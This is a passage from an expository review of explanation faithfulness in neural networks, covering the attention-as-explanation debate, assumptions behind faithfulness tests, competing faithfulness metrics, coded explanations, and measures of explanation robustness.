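"Attention Is Not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. The paper compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, τ averaged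 about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out, and 0.37 between attention and gradients, which means the latter two rankings agreed on roughly 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On online posts about baseball and hockey, τ was only about 0.1.

The low agreement is probably due to the hidden states mixing information from different words. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately before averaging, attention's agreement with gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. This counts against another explanation they considered, that τ was low only because long texts contain many irrelevant words ranked in no particular order. Those words should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out too.

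Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing, but later evidence makes it look a little weaker. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes a 2021 comparison in which LIME and four other standard methods agreed only slightly with one another, on both recurrent networks and a newer architecture. If the methods used as the standard don't agree, an explanation's failure to match one of them is not much of a failing.

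The second expectation produced the famous result. Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states and final layer as they were, and changed only the weights. First they shuffled the weights at random, 100 times for each text. Then they searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. For a single alternative, the search amounts to

maximize JSD(α′, α) subject to TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) ≤ ε.

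Here α and ŷ are the original weights and prediction, and α′ and ŷ′ are the new ones. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of weights are on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities. With two labels, it equals the absolute change in either label's probability. For classification they set ε at 0.01.

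One negative review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and the model scored it 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. The original weights highlighted "waste", but the search found weights that highlighted "was" and still gave a score of 0.01. Even randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the score by only 0.006. Across the datasets, the search often found weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals.

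One exception was a task where the model had to detect from hospital records whether a patient had diabetes. For patients it classified as diabetic, changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such records are very strong evidence of diabetes, so the model needs them to make that classification.

From this they infer that we can't say the model made its prediction *because* it attended to particular words. They regard the alternative weights as equally plausible explanations, and argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible. But two words can each be enough for a verdict, as with "great" and "love" in the earlier film review, and then both are, in a good sense, responsible. Nobody would think so of "was", but that is because we know English, not because the experiment rules it out.

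### Why alternatives are easy to find

Some simple algebra shows why the search succeeds so often. A two-label classifier reduces h to a single number. Because h is a weighted average, that number is itself a weighted average of one number per position:

s = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α_T s_T,

where s_t is the score that the final layer would give to the hidden state at position t alone. Suppose four positions have scores of −6, −5, −5 and −4. Putting all the weight on the second position gives −5. So does putting it all on the third, or splitting it equally between the first and last.

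An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and so 179 weights. The weights must add up to 1 and produce the right s, but these two equations leave 177 independent ways to vary them without changing the output, as long as no weight becomes negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter make much the same point, and add that searching separately for each text makes alternative weights even easier to find. In a recurrent network, the hidden states around "waste" may well carry its negative meaning too. If so, a large weight at "was" can give a strongly negative score even if the word "was" contributes nothing.

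### "An explanation" or "the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection is that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the component that computes them. The weights in a trained model aren't arbitrary, because the attention component learned to produce them while the other parts learned to use them. Jain and Wallace found alternative weights for one text at a time, but they didn't find a model that would produce those weights. They acknowledged this, writing that the attention component might assign their alternatives a low likelihood.

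This objection is strong against treating the alternatives as rival explanations, since the model did not attend to *was*. It is weaker against the experiment as an intervention, because an intervention can use a value that the network could not have produced by itself on that input. The experiment shows that the output often depended very little on where the weights were. That is a problem for the claim that the weights *caused* the prediction, but not for the claim that they *point to* the important words, since they can do that accurately without influencing the output.

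The second objection is that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false or meaningless. That was true of the refused loan applicant's two counterfactuals, but the heatmaps for "waste" and "was" come with no predictions to compare. If we take a heatmap to mean that deleting the highlighted word would change the verdict, we can test this without a rival heatmap by deleting the word, as leave-one-out does. Jain and Wallace's less famous correlation experiment therefore seems to bear more directly on faithfulness.

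Wiegreffe and Pinter think this objection succeeds if an explanation only has to be plausible. But if the explanation has to be faithful, they accept that a model's ability to produce very different weights for the same prediction is a real problem, which is why they looked for rivals properly. Jain and Wallace had allowed that several explanations might be acceptable, though they would prefer a model to highlight all of them. Jacovi and Goldberg later traced the dispute to the two pairs' different assumptions about how to evaluate an explanation.

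### Four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on two-label tasks, using the same recurrent design. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

The first test was whether the model needs attention. They trained a second version of each model with every attention weight fixed at the same value. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on short news articles from the AG News collection, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts. They dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The fall was larger on IMDb (0.902 to 0.879), on a task about types of anaemia (0.938 to 0.899) and on the diabetes task (0.775 to 0.706). They kept SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews, as a borderline case (0.831 to 0.822).

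This is a sensible way to choose test cases, but it shows only that *some* model can do the task without attention. A model trained with attention may still rely on it. To find out, we would have to set that model's attention weights equal without retraining it. Jain and Wallace did something close to this when they shuffled the weights.

For the second test, they trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds, the arbitrary starting point for the random numbers used in training. The differences between these models' attention weights give a baseline for judging whether a rival explanation is meaningfully different, a standard that nobody in the dispute had set before. On SST, the weights varied surprisingly little. For patients without diabetes, changing the seed alone changed the weights considerably, which made the large differences that Jain and Wallace had found there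 less impressive.

The third test looks for a rival that is a complete model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new network to imitate the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimized

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b).

The subscript *b* marks the original (base) model and *a* its adversary. The first term penalizes the adversary when its predictions differ from the base model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are. The minus sign in front of it rewards the adversary for moving its weights away from the base model's, and λ sets the size of that reward. The adversary has one set of parameters for all texts, so it can't be tuned separately to each review.

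They did find rivals. For each dataset, the table gives the most accurate adversary whose weights differed from the original's by an average JSD of at least 0.4.

| Dataset | F1, original model | F1, adversary | Average change in prediction (TVD) | Average difference in weights (JSD, at most 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
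| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

When λ was 0 and nothing pushed the weights apart, the average JSD was only between 0.04 and 0.10, so these adversaries diverged far more than imitation alone would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that the results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but add that the text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated how easy. On IMDb, pushing the average JSD up to 0.69 raised the change in prediction to about 0.04, while on SST the weights could move almost as far as one liked with hardly any change in prediction. In one review praising "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on a single word, while the trained adversary still spread its weight over several.

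In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They built a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, and forced it to combine the words using weights supplied from elsewhere. If the weights identify informative words, they should help a network that can't see context. The adversaries in this test used λ = 0.001, which made their weights more extreme than those in the table above.

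| Weights supplied to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned for itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, though only slightly on SST. The adversary's weights did much worse than equal weights on SST and IMDb. Their F1 of 0.592 on SST is lower than the score of about 0.67 that a network would get by calling every sentence positive. The IMDb adversary was itself as accurate as the original model (0.905 against 0.902), so poor classification by the adversary doesn't explain why its weights did badly.

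On the anaemia task, the adversary looks like a successful rival by Wiegreffe and Pinter's own standards. Its weights worked as well as the original's, scoring 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data. Most of the examples are positive, and positive records tend to contain a few words that indicate the diagnosis. These words are hard for an adversary to avoid, so its weights stayed closer to the original's, with an average JSD of 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. This explanation is weak, because 0.58 is still most of the way to the maximum. Equal weights already scored 0.873 on this task, so the test also had less room to separate good weights from bad ones.

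Failing as a guide doesn't prove that the adversary's weights are unfaithful, either. A recurrent network can store what it has learned about "waste" in the hidden state at "was" and attend to "was". Those weights would be useless to a network that sees only the word "was", but they would correctly show where the adversary read its information. The test is good at showing whether weights pick out informative *words*, which is what most people want from a heatmap, but that isn't quite the same as showing what the model relied on.

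### Which rivals count

Jain and Wallace showed that in many recurrent classifiers the prediction hardly depends on the exact attention weights, and that the weights agree only modestly with what happens when words are deleted. It is therefore risky to call a highlighted word the reason for a prediction. Their results don't rule out that the weights carry some information about the model's reasoning, and the simpler network suggests that they often do. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the original evidence had overstated the problem, and that its size depends on the dataset. They also confirmed that some real models have very different attention weights but nearly identical predictions, which they say should give pause to anyone hoping for "one true, faithful interpretation".

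A serious rival must therefore meet two conditions. A real model must be able to produce it, which excludes weights pasted in from outside. It must also differ from the first explanation by more than two ordinary training runs differ from each other, which excludes meaningless differences. Identifying those differences requires a seed baseline.

Meeting both conditions isn't enough for a rival to discredit the first explanation, because the trained adversary is a *different model*, and a faithful explanation of it may well be different too. The adversary does show that a model's predictions don't determine its weights, so good predictions can't establish that a heatmap is faithful. To discredit the original explanation, we would need to show that it makes a false prediction about the original model.

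A 2020 experiment that Bibal and colleagues describe weakened the case for attention as an explanation more than any rival explanation did, because it produced models whose own attention heatmaps were misleading. The researchers trained several kinds of network on data in which words such as pronouns gave away the answer, and penalized the networks for attending to those words. The networks kept using the words, but the heatmaps no longer showed it, so people looking at the heatmaps could believe that a gender-biased model was unbiased. These heatmaps would pass a repeatability test if the same penalty produced the same pattern under every random seed.

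Researchers have since applied the idea of a baseline to other methods. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applies it to ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and measuring the effect on the output. The components here are attention heads, the many small attention units inside a modern language model. A drop in performance after switching off one head supports a causal claim only if it is larger than the drop from switching off comparable heads, such as random ones or others in the same layer, on data that wasn't used to choose the head. A drop of zero can also mislead, because accuracy can't fall if the model was already doing as badly as possible on the task.

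### Attention in transformers

Current language models are transformers, which apply attention repeatedly. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used in experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, giving 144 sets of attention weights instead of one. The original dispute carries over in part. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, still concludes from it mainly that the output doesn't uniquely determine the attention weights. The mixing of words that caused trouble in recurrent networks also happens in transformers. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, found that by the middle layers the vector at a word's position had lost much of its resemblance to that word. When they shuffled the word vectors or added noise to the attention scores, the attention maps still looked linguistically sensible, so a sensible-looking map is poor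 evidence of linguistic processing.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, intervened on attention directly. They studied function words and punctuation, which seem to help models keep track of context, because inserting commas at clause boundaries made later words easier to predict. If attention to these tokens were the reason, increasing it should help. Raising it by 16 to 24% had no effect on GPT-2 or a small Llama model, may have harmed a larger Llama model, and had mixed effects that roughly cancelled out on a fourth model. They conclude that such tokens matter through the information in their hidden states, and that average attention mostly just describes the model. The evidence is limited, since they ran the Llama models with only two seeds each and changed every head in the same way. Wiegreffe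 and Pinter's first objection also applies, because none of these models had learned to work with the altered attention.

The most encouraging result for attention comes from treating the heads separately. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) give an example in which Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. One head attended to the three distances the model mentioned in its answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated text. Averaging over all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

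Their method learns how far to trust each head. For 2,000 training examples they removed random parts of the text, 32 times per example, and recorded how the probability of the model's response changed. They then fitted one coefficient per head, so that the importance of a piece of text is

importance = Σ θ_k × (attention from head k to that piece),

where the sum runs over all heads and θ_k is the coefficient for head k. On new texts, these scores predicted the effects of removing text about as well as a method that performs many removals for each new text. They did so even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. The coefficients also carried over fairly well from a general set of examples to specific tasks. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate which regions of an image a model relies on as it reasons.

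Attention weights can therefore support a causally faithful attribution, at least for the effects of removing text. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to run the model 64,000 times with text removed to learn which attention heads to rely on.

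## What do tests of faithfulness assume about a model's reasoning?

Researchers can observe a model's outputs but not its reasoning, so any test of faithfulness needs an assumption that connects the two. Jacovi and Goldberg examined the tests in use in 2020 and found no consistent definition of faithfulness behind them, but they identified three assumptions that researchers had mostly left unstated. None of the three holds in general, and later studies found that different tests can give opposite results for the same explanation.

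### Keeping people out of the test

Jacovi and Goldberg want tests that don't rely on human judgement. They reject two kinds of evidence for faithfulness: people's approval of an explanation and people's performance when using one. The random highlights are their example of the second. They also exclude tests that rely on correct answers supplied by people, since a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes too. They make no exception for models whose designers call them "inherently interpretable", a description researchers had once applied to attention.

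A reading-comprehension experiment illustrates why human reasoning is a poor standard. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it got 65.7% right. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time, usually with little loss of confidence. For many of these answers, a heatmap that gave the question almost no weight would probably be right, even though it would look absurd to a person.

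### Three assumptions

The table paraphrases the three assumptions and the tests that follow from them.

| Assumption | Content | Resulting test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two models give the same predictions exactly when they reason in the same way | A method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently, or if its explanation leads to decisions that differ from the model's |
| Prediction | Given similar inputs, a model decides similarly exactly when it reasons similarly | A method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs |
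| Linearity | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Heatmaps can sometimes be faithful, and erasing the highest-ranked parts should change the output most |

Jacovi and Goldberg present these as the working definitions of their field and leave the question of their validity to later work. They add that they "do not necessarily endorse" the linearity assumption.

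### Same outputs, different procedures

The model assumption fails for ordinary computer programs. Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms. One program might repeatedly pick out the smallest number left in a list, while another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Both return the same list for every input, but a correct explanation of each program would describe different steps.

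The assumption does hold in the other direction, because two models that follow the same procedure on the same input must give the same output. Only the first of its two tests depends on the direction that fails, since it rejects a method for explaining two models with matching outputs differently. (The trained adversary in the attention dispute seems persuasive largely because of this test.) The second test needs only the direction that holds. If we can run an explanation as a procedure and it gives a different answer from the model, it can't be a complete account of what the model did.

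Lyu and colleagues therefore reject the first test and recommend tests of the second kind, in which somebody uses the explanation to predict the model's output. Success in such a test doesn't prove faithfulness, because either sorting program would predict the other's output perfectly. An explanation can also reveal the answer. When a model has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, an explanation that contains the word "not" probably goes with the answer "contradiction", and a second model can learn to predict the answer from that word. An explanation that merely repeated the answer would get a perfect score.

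However, rejecting the first test altogether seems too strong. Leave-one-out scores depend only on a model's outputs, so they must be identical for two models that agree on every possible input, and any difference would reveal an error. Only explanations that describe internal steps, as attention weights do, have a good reason to differ between such models. In practice, nobody can check every input, and two models that agree on a test set may still disagree on the shortened texts that leave-one-out uses.

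### From faithfulness to robustness

The prediction assumption makes robustness a condition of faithfulness. If a model's reasoning is similar whenever its inputs and outputs are similar, then faithful explanations must be similar too, so unstable explanations must be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this test is much better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it, since a proof might require checking the entire range of inputs.

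The two similar cat pictures, which a model classified using different features, showed how the assumption could fail. Ju and colleagues looked for real cases. They argue that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, because with two labels even a model that reasoned at random would give the same label half the time.

Ju and colleagues couldn't use attributions to detect a change in reasoning, because the reliability of attributions was in question. So they built a classifier with two stages. The first selected about 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and the second received only those words. They then searched for synonym replacements that would keep the classifier's verdict the same but change the selection as much as possible. When they allowed changes to 10% of the words, 31.8% of sentences had a version where the model selected entirely different words,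 even when synonyms counted as the same word. With changes to 20% of the words, the figure was 50.5%.

These are worst cases found by a deliberate search, so ordinary synonyms should change the selected words less. A fifth of a short sentence is also only a few words, which makes it easier for two selections not to overlap. Because the first stage reads the whole sentence, it might have reached the same verdict for the same reasons both times and passed on different words. But the second stage did receive different words, so a faithful attribution for that stage would have had to change.

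An unstable explanation may therefore mean that the explanation is unfaithful or that the model's own reasoning is unstable. Ju and colleagues suggest reducing this ambiguity by testing explanation methods on models trained to resist such substitutions and by excluding low-confidence predictions. Lyu and colleagues don't recommend robustness as a measure of faithfulness, though they think stable explanations are easier for people to understand. This directly challenges the view that robustness is necessary for faithfulness, but it doesn't rule out the weaker view that instability is evidence against an explanation.

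### When words do not add up

If words contributed independently, we could write a model's score as

m(x) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_n z_n,

where z_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it isn't, w_i is that word's fixed contribution, and b is the score with no words at all. A heatmap could then simply report the w's. But suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of "positive" (the numbers are invented):

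| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| The film is not bad | 0.8 |
| The film is bad | 0.1 |
| The film is not | 0.5 |
| The film is | 0.5 |

"Bad" raises the score by 0.3 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is absent, so no single number can describe its effect in both cases. Leave-one-out assigns 0.7 to "not" and 0.3 to "bad". Adding these suggests that deleting both words should lower the score by 1.0, but it lowers the score by only 0.3.

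Another problem with erasure tests is that deleting words leaves strange text. Lyu and colleagues describe an image experiment in which researchers removed the features that a method ranked most important, then retrained the model on what was left. The retrained model still had decent accuracy with 90% of the features removed. Some of the drop in performance in ordinary erasure tests may therefore come from the strangeness of the altered input. But retraining doesn't solve the problem, because it produces a different model from the one we wanted to explain.

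Ju and colleagues object that an erasure test is itself an attribution method. A test that deletes one word and measures the change, for example, is the leave-one-out method. They compared leave-one-out with two other attribution methods on a classifier of film-review sentences. Marg replaces a word with likely alternatives instead of deleting it. HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing the words around it with filler tokens. The table shows each method's score on one standard metric (higher is better) for three ways of altering the text.

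| Attribution method | Delete important words | Replace important words | Blank out unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure the similarity between two methods instead of faithfulness. This is partly right, but each test also measures how the model responds to a particular change. If causal faithfulness is relative to a family of interventions, then leave-one-out *should* score best when the intervention is deletion. It is a mistake to declare a winner without naming the intervention. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that a model's training support the interventions, which would exclude deletion for many existing models.

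### Why every method fails a yes-or-no test

Researchers had mostly used the three assumptions to show that a method was unfaithful, by finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely and thought it unproductive. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information. They infer that an explanation will differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs, by the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two).

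That inference works better for explanations meant to be complete, such as a small model used in place of a large one, than for partial ones. For example, "A guarantor would have secured the loan" is true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the bank's model.

A theorem about graph networks supports their pessimism better. These networks take in nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. The paper proves that if a network of the ordinary kind never gives two different graphs the same internal summary, the only strictly faithful explanation of its output for a graph is the entire graph. That explanation is useless because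 it would be the same whatever the network had learned.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose instead to measure *how* faithful a method is, and where. One way is to grade it separately for each model and task, since a method might be good enough for film reviews but not for question answering. The other is to grade it by region of the input space, down to individual decisions, so that we could rely on an explanation of one case even if the method fails elsewhere. They wanted a standard for when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful in practice, but left others to define it.

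### Grades that depend on the measure

Grading an explanation method only helps if the grade doesn't depend too much on how we measure it. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give an example where it does. They compared four methods for explaining how a classifier labelled the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked first and leave-one-out last when the measure was the fraction of words one has to erase, in order of importance, before the label changes. When the measure was sufficiency, leave-one-out ranked first and LIME last.

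Chan and colleagues paired explanations from real methods with random scores, using 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and model, and counted how often each of six measures rated the real explanation as more faithful. With the language model BERT, comprehensiveness did so 77% of the time and sufficiency 74%. A measure that checks only whether deleting the top word changes the model's prediction did so 8% of the time, mainly because deleting one word rarely changes the prediction, so most pairs tie. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but their comparison assumes that the real explanations were nearly always more faithful than the random ones.

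The problem affects self-explanations as well as attributions. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two measures disagreed on about 48% of cases in one question-answering dataset.

Azzolin and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for graph networks. They showed that the existing sufficiency measures are all versions of

expected value of d(output on G, output on G′),

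where G is the original graph, G′ keeps the explanation but changes some of the rest, and d is a measure of the difference between two outputs. To define a particular measure, one has to choose d and the changes that are allowed. For some networks and graphs, a different choice of changes can move the score by the entire range of d. A bank could therefore certify an explanation as faithful and mislead its customers, simply by not disclosing how it had altered the inputs.

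Their experiment is less striking than the theorem. They scored the explanations of three graph networks under two kinds of change, and the networks ranked differently under each. On familiar data, one network led another by 81 to 78 when the changes included swapping in parts of other graphs, but trailed it by 82 to 84 when the changes only deleted edges. The scores varied by one to three points between training runs, so a reversal this small could easily be chance.

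A common test of whether an explanation is necessary deletes all of it and measures how much the output changes. This test can give a good explanation and a bad one the same score. Suppose a network classifies each node in a chain using only that node and its immediate neighbour. A good explanation for the first node contains the first two nodes, while a bad one contains the whole chain. Deleting either explanation cuts the first node off from its neighbour, so both get the same score. The same can happen with text, where an explanation that marks every word as important has perfect sufficiency and usually excellent comprehensiveness. Comparisons are therefore fair only between explanations of the same length.

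### Explanations that carry the answer in code

Some explanations meet the usual definition of faithfulness but still mislead. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They discuss two-stage text classifiers like the one Ju and colleagues later used. The first stage selects words from the text, and the second classifies the text using only those words, so researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation by design. But the first stage could classify the text itself and encode the result in its selection, perhaps by choosing words near the start of the text for "positive" and near the end for "negative".

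Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict such classifiers' verdicts from the positions of the selected words alone. On IMDb reviews, their predictions were right 69% of the time for one design and 54% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the second stage used the positions. Reviewers may simply put praise and criticism in different places. Jacovi and Goldberg propose redefining faithfulness as accurately attributing causes to the model, and also requiring that the explanation's causal role match what people will infer from it.

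Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) built clear cases of such coding in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*. In their simplest dataset, every graph contains red and blue nodes plus exactly one green and one violet node, and the network must decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The first stage can count the colours and then pass on the violet node for "yes" or the green node for "no", so the second stage only has to learn this code. The network is then always right, even though the node given as its explanation is always irrelevant to the question.

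They trained three network designs on four datasets to produce false explanations like these, and their accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points. They then measured what share of the false explanations each faithfulness test rejected, using up to 50 altered graphs per case. The table gives the range across the three designs.

| Test | Coloured nodes | Images of digits | Molecules | Film-review sentences |
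|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the rest of the graph for part of another | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Delete random edges outside the explanation | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Their new test | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

The new test adds various parts of the original graph back to the explanation and rejects the explanation if any combination changes the network's prediction. It still missed about half the false explanations on two datasets, and it can reject faithful ones when the network's prediction on a partial graph is unreliable. Networks can also learn such codes without anyone intending it. One design, trained on the digit images in the normal way, learned to highlight background pixels.

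Relying on robustness is risky because these coded explanations can look perfectly stable. In the coloured-node example, any change to the red and blue nodes that preserves the verdict also preserves the explanation. Retraining might expose the code, because a second network could just as well use green for "yes" and violet for "no".

### Comparing explanations with chance

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, put two of these lessons into practice by testing every explanation with more than one intervention and comparing it with random choices of words. For each text they keep the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest, and either delete the others or replace them with tokens from other texts (which they call retrieval infill). They then calculate

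retention = (s(altered text) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text)),

where s is the model's score for its original prediction. A retention of 1 means that the altered text preserves the prediction completely, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty text. They repeat this for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is chance.

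In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, while an empty text scores 0.50. "Gorgeous" and "seductive" rank highest by attention. When only those two words remain, the score is 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) ≈ 0.79, and the win rate is 92%. When other tokens replace the removed words, the score is 0.61, retention falls to 0.39 and the win rate falls to 68%. On their scale, the first result is "faithful" and the second is just above the borderline for "faithful", although they label the second "weakly faithful".

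Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each, and four English tasks, for a total of 56 combinations. They used 500 texts per task. With deletion, 18 combinations had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these used gradients, which often ranked words such as "a" highest. Half of the 18 were within five percentage points of chance, so many of these explanations were nearly uninformative rather than strongly misleading. The result still undermines the assumption behind Chan and colleagues' comparison that explanations from real methods are nearly always more faithful than random ones.

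In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching between deletion and infill moved the win rate for attention across 55%, the threshold for positive evidence. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. Most gaps on short texts were small, with a median of 1.7 points. On long film reviews, infill usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves little that resembles normal text.

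These results support Jacovi and Goldberg's call to grade faithfulness by model and task. With deletion, gradients for Llama 3.1 had a win rate of 97.2% on the sentence-pair task but only 46.0% on short film reviews. The results also suggest that each grade should be reported with the intervention used. Human judgement would have been little help in predicting the grades. For three models on the sentence-pair task, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked as important. However, they averaged attention over all heads, which probably makes attention look worse than it is, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that some heads are much more informative than others.

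Basu and Chakraborty advise researchers to report both interventions and to treat agreement between them as strong evidence. This applies the idea of robustness to the verdict on an explanation, and they offer little support for the advice. They cite four explanations they considered clearly unfaithful, which all had a win rate of 0% under both interventions. But they considered them unfaithful because gradients had picked "a" over words like "gorgeous", which is a judgement about plausibility.

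## How is the robustness of an explanation measured?

Researchers usually measure an explanation's robustness by changing the input slightly, explaining the model's output again and comparing the two explanations. Random changes show how stable the explanation typically is, while searching for the change that alters the explanation most tests the worst case. Most of the well-known measures rely on this kind of search, so their results depend on how effective it is.

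### Early measures for tables and images

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, used a ratio from calculus, the local Lipschitz ratio:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ close to x.

Here φ(x) is the explanation for input x, written as a list of importance scores, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. If moving the input by 0.1 can move the explanation by 0.5, the ratio is at least 5.

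Testing every neighbour is impossible, so an optimizer chose each new trial based on the results of earlier ones. It ran 200 trials per input for most methods, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP because they are slow. (SHAP scores a feature by how much the output changes, on average, when that feature is added to a combination of the others.) LIME and SHAP still tended to be less stable than gradient-based methods, even though the optimizer had fewer trials in which to find instability. Gradient-based methods could also be unstable. An almost invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved a network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but produced a very different map of the important pixels.

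The ratio has no upper limit and no ideal value, so it is useful only for comparisons. Even these can mislead, because doubling every importance score doubles the ratio without changing which features matter most. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) prefer a score between 0 and 1. They also test with altered records that resemble real data rather than searching for the worst case.

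Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, treated the problem as an attack. Their attacker solves

maximize D(I(x), I(x + δ)) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and the same predicted label,

where I(x) is the map of pixel importance, δ is the change to the image and D measures how far the map has moved. The attacker takes up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that increases D. In one picture, the attack moved the important region from a truck to a cloud above it, and the network still labelled the picture "trailer truck".

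Randomly making each pixel slightly brighter or darker (ε = 8) also changed the maps. Across 512 photographs, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps hardly changed, but this measure overstates the difference because a shift to the next pixel counts as a complete loss.

For explanations that use the gradient, Ghorbani and colleagues trace the instability to curvature in the model:

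∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ.

S is the model's score, ∇S is its gradient, and H is the Hessian, which measures how fast the gradient changes. In a linear model H is zero, so the explanation is the same for every input. Because H is nonzero in a deep network, an attacker can make thousands of tiny pixel changes that all shift the gradient in the same direction.

### Sensitivity

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) applied these ideas to text in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*. They proposed sensitivity and stability as two further criteria for faithfulness because comprehensiveness and sufficiency are measured by deleting words, which leaves text unlike anything the model saw in training.

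For *sensitivity*, the words stay in place but their embeddings change. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents a token. Let r be the tokens that an explanation ranks highest. Then

ε(r) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(e(x) + δ) ≠ y,

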